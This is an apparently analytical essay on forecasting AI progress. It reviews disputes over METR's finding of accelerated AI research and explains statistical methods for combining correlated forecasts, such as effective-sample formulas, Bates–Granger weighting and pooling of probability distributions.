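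Davidson accepts the assessment and agrees with the AI Futures Project about dates, concluding that AI is further along than expected and also improving faster. Cotra, whose January and March forecasts were about horizons, now extrapolates the acceleration itself and finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but also complains that they should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the pace of their own research.

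Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed position. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but didn't rule out computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold with no help from AI. Cotra's square-root rule gives a similar figure. Under that rule, the doubling also halves the staff uplift needed for any given pace, so the 4–6x uplift that Anthropic's results seemed to require would become 2–3x, close to what technical workers reported in METR's survey.

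Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely expanded its experiments, because more productive researchers can use more computing power. Davidson thought computing power had not accelerated to match the extra labour. Outsiders can't settle this because parts of METR's assessment are redacted.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that staff report. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put it at 12x. Tadepalli calculates that even with a speed-up of 7x, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, they answered 40% of their team, which implies an uplift of about 1.3x and an overall acceleration of 1.10–1.12x. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is probably higher, but not by very much. Google's return to the frontier with Gemini 4 also suggests that the uplift is modest, because Google's research automation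 looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

The forecasters who tied a large acceleration to horizons of a month or more may still be roughly correct if Tadepalli is right, in which case the November forecasts gave too much weight to a single assessment. If METR is right, acceleration began at a far shorter horizon than those forecasters assumed. The dispute matters most for forecasts of AC and SAR. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so even a confirmed acceleration would be little evidence of how quickly SAR would lead to TED-AI, which may need data from fields where AI companies can't easily collect it.

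## How should overlapping evidence be combined?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo found it striking that he got nearly the same date for AC from horizons, uplift and revenue. The three methods have a lot in common, so a mistake in one date is likely to appear in the others too. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the date is about right than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

Better coding agents raise horizons, uplift and revenue, so a year in which agents improved unusually fast makes all three trends look steep. All three methods also rely on the same model of effective compute growth, and if growth is slower than the model assumes, all three dates are too early. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods, and someone who has just been impressed by a new AI model may well raise their estimate of today's uplift and lower the horizon they think AC requires.

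### How many independent estimates are there?

The correlation between two methods' errors, r, measures how far they go wrong together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, give the error of an average of n forecasts. If each forecast has an error variance (average squared error) of σ² and every pair has the same correlation r, the average has an error variance of

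(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m unrelated forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three methods with a correlation of 0.8, this is 3/2.6, or about 1.15.

| Correlation of errors | Three methods are worth | Ten methods are worth | Upper limit, however many methods |
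|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The idea goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes its surprising consequence: one more expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds very little.

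The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation between methods of forecasting AI, but it isn't extreme. Diebold and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.80–0.84 for professional economists' forecasts of American growth and 0.58–0.65 for their forecasts of inflation. The survey they used has about 40 participants, who by the formula are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and about 1.6 on inflation. The participants work at different institutions, but an unexpected recession makes them all wrong in the same direction. An unexpected chip shortage would do the same to most AI forecasts.

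Averaging three independent methods would reduce the typical error by 42%. At a correlation of 0.8, it reduces it by only 7%.

### What Kokotajlo's agreement is worth

Kokotajlo did have a reason to take some confidence from the result. He guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, and the group ran the calculations afterwards, so he could hardly have made the methods agree on purpose. (Lifland, by contrast, had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.) Kokotajlo also got a similar date by comparing real events with *AI 2027*, although he helped to write that scenario. He concluded only that he should be somewhat more confident, which seems about right.

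Guessing the inputs blind prevents anyone from deliberately steering the methods toward agreement, but it doesn't remove shared errors, which also produce agreement. Suppose each method's date is typically wrong by 12 months, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors are unrelated, two methods give dates within three months of each other 14% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 31%. Close agreement may therefore mean that both methods are accurate, or that both contain the same mistake.

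Agreement between people would be more reassuring than agreement between one person's methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods did. They asked people to estimate correlations rather than dates, so the result may not carry over exactly. In August, the AC medians of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters ranged over 26 months. That spread is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the close agreement between one person's three methods, but it may still understate the uncertainty, since the three forecasters work together and use the same model.

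### The Bates and Granger rule

So far every method has had the same typical error, but more accurate methods should get more weight. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how much. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces their original example, which compares two sets of monthly forecasts over a year. Simply averaging the two sets reduced the mean squared error from 196 and 188 to 150. The errors partly cancelled out because their correlation was only about 0.56.

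For two unbiased estimates, meaning estimates that are no more likely to be too early than too late, let σ₁ and σ₂ be their standard errors (the typical sizes of their errors) and r the correlation. The weight on estimate 1 that minimises the squared error of the combination is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and estimate 2 gets 1 − w. The table applies the rule to standard errors of 1 and 1.5, which could be in years.

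| Correlation | Weight on the sharper estimate | Standard error with the best weights | Standard error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 0.997 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 0.98 | 1.19 |

If the two estimates' errors are uncorrelated, the weaker estimate is well worth including because it reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.83. When the correlation is 0.6, the weaker estimate gets 7% of the weight and reduces the standard error by less than half a percent, so a forecaster could use the sharper estimate alone with almost no loss of precision.

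The weight of 124% in the last row is correct, because the weaker estimate's weight can be negative. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the two standard errors, here 1/1.5, or 0.67. Above that level, both estimates mostly contain the same error, and the weaker one contains more of it. If the weaker estimate is later than the sharper one, the shared error has probably made both too late, and the best guess is earlier than either. A guessed correlation is not a good enough basis for a negative weight, since a small change in the guess changes the weight a lot.

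### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters can't yet apply the rule properly to AI timelines. With three methods, it requires three standard errors and three correlations, which forecasters would have to estimate from past forecasts with known outcomes. No method has a scored forecast of the arrival of AC, SAR or TED-AI, and when AC arrives, each method will have exactly one.

Forecasts of next year's horizon or benchmark scores can be checked much sooner, but they test only whether a trend continued. They don't test the guess about which horizon, uplift or revenue corresponds to AC, and much of the error may lie in that guess.

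Badly estimated weights can be worse than equal weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that random errors in the weights generally increase the error of the combined forecast. In the simplest case, where these errors average to zero and are unrelated to the forecasts, estimated weights beat a 50:50 split only if they typically miss the best weight by less than the 50:50 split does. In the first row of the table, the best weight is 69%, so the estimate must typically be within about 19 percentage points of it.

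Equal weights have done surprisingly well in practice. Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that simple combinations often do about as well as complex ones. He also cites studies in which weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reached much the same conclusion in *Forecast combinations*. In the M4 competition, which tested methods on a large collection of data series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

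Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average, or weights that ignore correlations, when past data are scarce. They add that structural changes tend to harm complicated schemes more than simple ones. AI forecasting has both problems, since the record is short and companies have changed how they train models several times. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives the same explanation for why simple methods perform well, but also proposes a way to take some account of skill, so forecasters may be able to improve on equal weights.

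Most of this evidence comes from forecasts of things like sales and economic growth, where every method predicts the same quantity and the outcome is known within months or a few years. It supports weighting methods equally only when they are all reasonable ways to forecast the same event, which excludes any method that measures something else.

The result of equal weighting also depends on how one counts the methods. If a forecaster extends METR's chart from four different starting years and adds one revenue forecast, weighting all five equally gives task horizons 80% of the total weight. It is better to group methods that share most of their errors, give each group the same weight, and divide that weight within the group. In August, for example, the AI Futures Project's uplift and revenue methods both used figures from Anthropic, which is a reason to group them together.

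### Averaging or multiplying probabilities

A forecast is usually a probability distribution over dates, and there are two basic ways to combine distributions. One is to average the probabilities for each period, as the AI Futures Project does with its weighted mixture. The other is to multiply them and rescale so that they add up to 100%. The two approaches give very different results when one method gives a much later date than the others, as this invented example shows.

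| | Before 2030 | 2030–2034 | 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early method | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Late method | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Averaged | 37.5% | 27% | 35.5% |
| Multiplied | 31% | 63% | 6% |

Averaging keeps both possibilities open. It retains about half of the 70% chance that the late method gave to 2035 or later. Multiplying reduces that chance to 6%, because the early method gave the period only 1%. It also makes 2030–2034 the most likely period by far, though neither method made it the most likely. If the early method had given 2035 or later a 0% chance, the combined chance would also have been 0%, whatever the late method gave.

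Multiplying is correct if each distribution summarises separate evidence and the periods seemed equally likely beforehand. If the evidence overlaps, multiplying counts the shared part twice. For example, multiplying the early method by a copy of itself raises the chance of a date before 2030 from 70% to 85% and cuts the chance of 2035 or later from 1% to about 0.02%, even though the copy adds no information. Averaging the method with its copy leaves the distribution unchanged. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) tested several ways of combining 85 people's probability estimates on 180 questions. Models that treated the estimates as independent were overconfident, and one that allowed for correlation did better.

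Averaging can have the opposite problem and produce a forecast that is too wide. Wang and colleagues explain that the variance of an averaged distribution is the average of the methods' variances plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose two methods give normal distributions centred on 2028 and 2034, each with a standard error of two years. Averaging gives a standard error of 3.6 years, while multiplying gives 1.4 years around 2031. If both methods' standard errors are accurate, the averaged forecast is too wide. But two methods with independent errors of two years should seldom be six years apart, so at least one of the standard errors is probably too small, and in that case the extra width is useful.

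A logarithmic pool with equal weights is one compromise between the two. It multiplies the square roots of the probabilities, which gives 35%, 50% and 15% in the example. Pooling a method with an exact copy of itself leaves the forecast unchanged, but a single method can still rule out a period completely by giving it zero probability.

For AI timelines, averaging is usually the safer choice. One method may give a much later date for AC than the others because it includes an obstacle they leave out, such as a shortage of training data. Narrow ranges from the other methods aren't evidence that the obstacle doesn't exist, so they shouldn't nearly eliminate the late date from the combined forecast.

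Halstead's August forecast can be read as this kind of averaging. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead felt this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Giving a quarter of the weight to an alternative view, with a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035, would have had the same effect. Others can dispute a written-down view more easily than a general allowance for unknown problems.

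### Why the weights should depend on the target

A method that forecasts one thing accurately can be nearly useless for forecasting another. METR's chart bears directly on next year's task horizon, but each step from there to AC, SAR and the automation of most paid work requires another guess, which adds error. Other evidence may bear on those targets more directly.

Lead time also matters, because some forecast errors shrink as the date gets closer. Diebold and colleagues found that the variance of errors in economists' inflation forecasts was two thirds larger four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. In a horizon extrapolation, a 25% error in the doubling time moves the forecast date by about two months if the required horizon is 2.6 doublings away, and by about seven months if it is 7.8 doublings away. But an error about which horizon AC requires doesn't shrink just because the date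 gets closer, so the method's main uncertainty about AC could remain almost until AC arrives.

The following case is an illustration of how the Bates and Granger rule turns such differences into weights. It compares a horizon extrapolation with all the other evidence combined, and the standard errors are rough guesses:

- For a horizon of one work month, the extrapolation gets a standard error of four months, about the effect of an error in METR's human timings.
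- For AC, add 13 months for the required length, half of the 26-month gap between a work week and three work years. Unrelated errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 14 months.
- For SAR, another 20 months for research taste brings the total to about 24.
- For most paid work, the guess is six years.

| Target | Standard error, horizons | Standard error, other evidence | Weight on horizons if r = 0.3 | Weight on horizons if r = 0.6 |
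|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one work month | 4 months | 8 months | 89% | all |
| AC | 14 months | 12 months | 39% | 31% |
| SAR | 24 months | 16 months | 23% | 7% |
| Most paid work | 72 months | 36 months | 11% | none |

("All" and "none" replace weights above 100% and below zero.)

The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on guessed errors. For AC, the best weights are so close to equal that there is no good reason to prefer them to an equal split. With a correlation of 0.3, they give a combined standard error of 10.4 months, compared with 10.5 for equal weights. The difference between the top and bottom rows is much more reliable, because it comes from what METR's tasks measure and would remain even if the guesses changed a lot.

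The choice of weights matters most when the methods disagree. Suppose a horizon extrapolation with an allowance for research taste puts SAR in June 2030, while uplift and the other evidence put it in December 2027. A weight of 7% on horizons gives February 2028, 23% gives July 2028, and equal weights give March 2029. The five-month difference between the first two results is due solely to the correlation, which nobody has measured.

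The combined date can also mislead by itself. If SAR depends mainly on whether research taste is hard to automate, it may arrive around 2027 or around 2030, with mid-2028 less likely than either. Averaging the two distributions, instead of giving a single weighted date, would preserve both possibilities.
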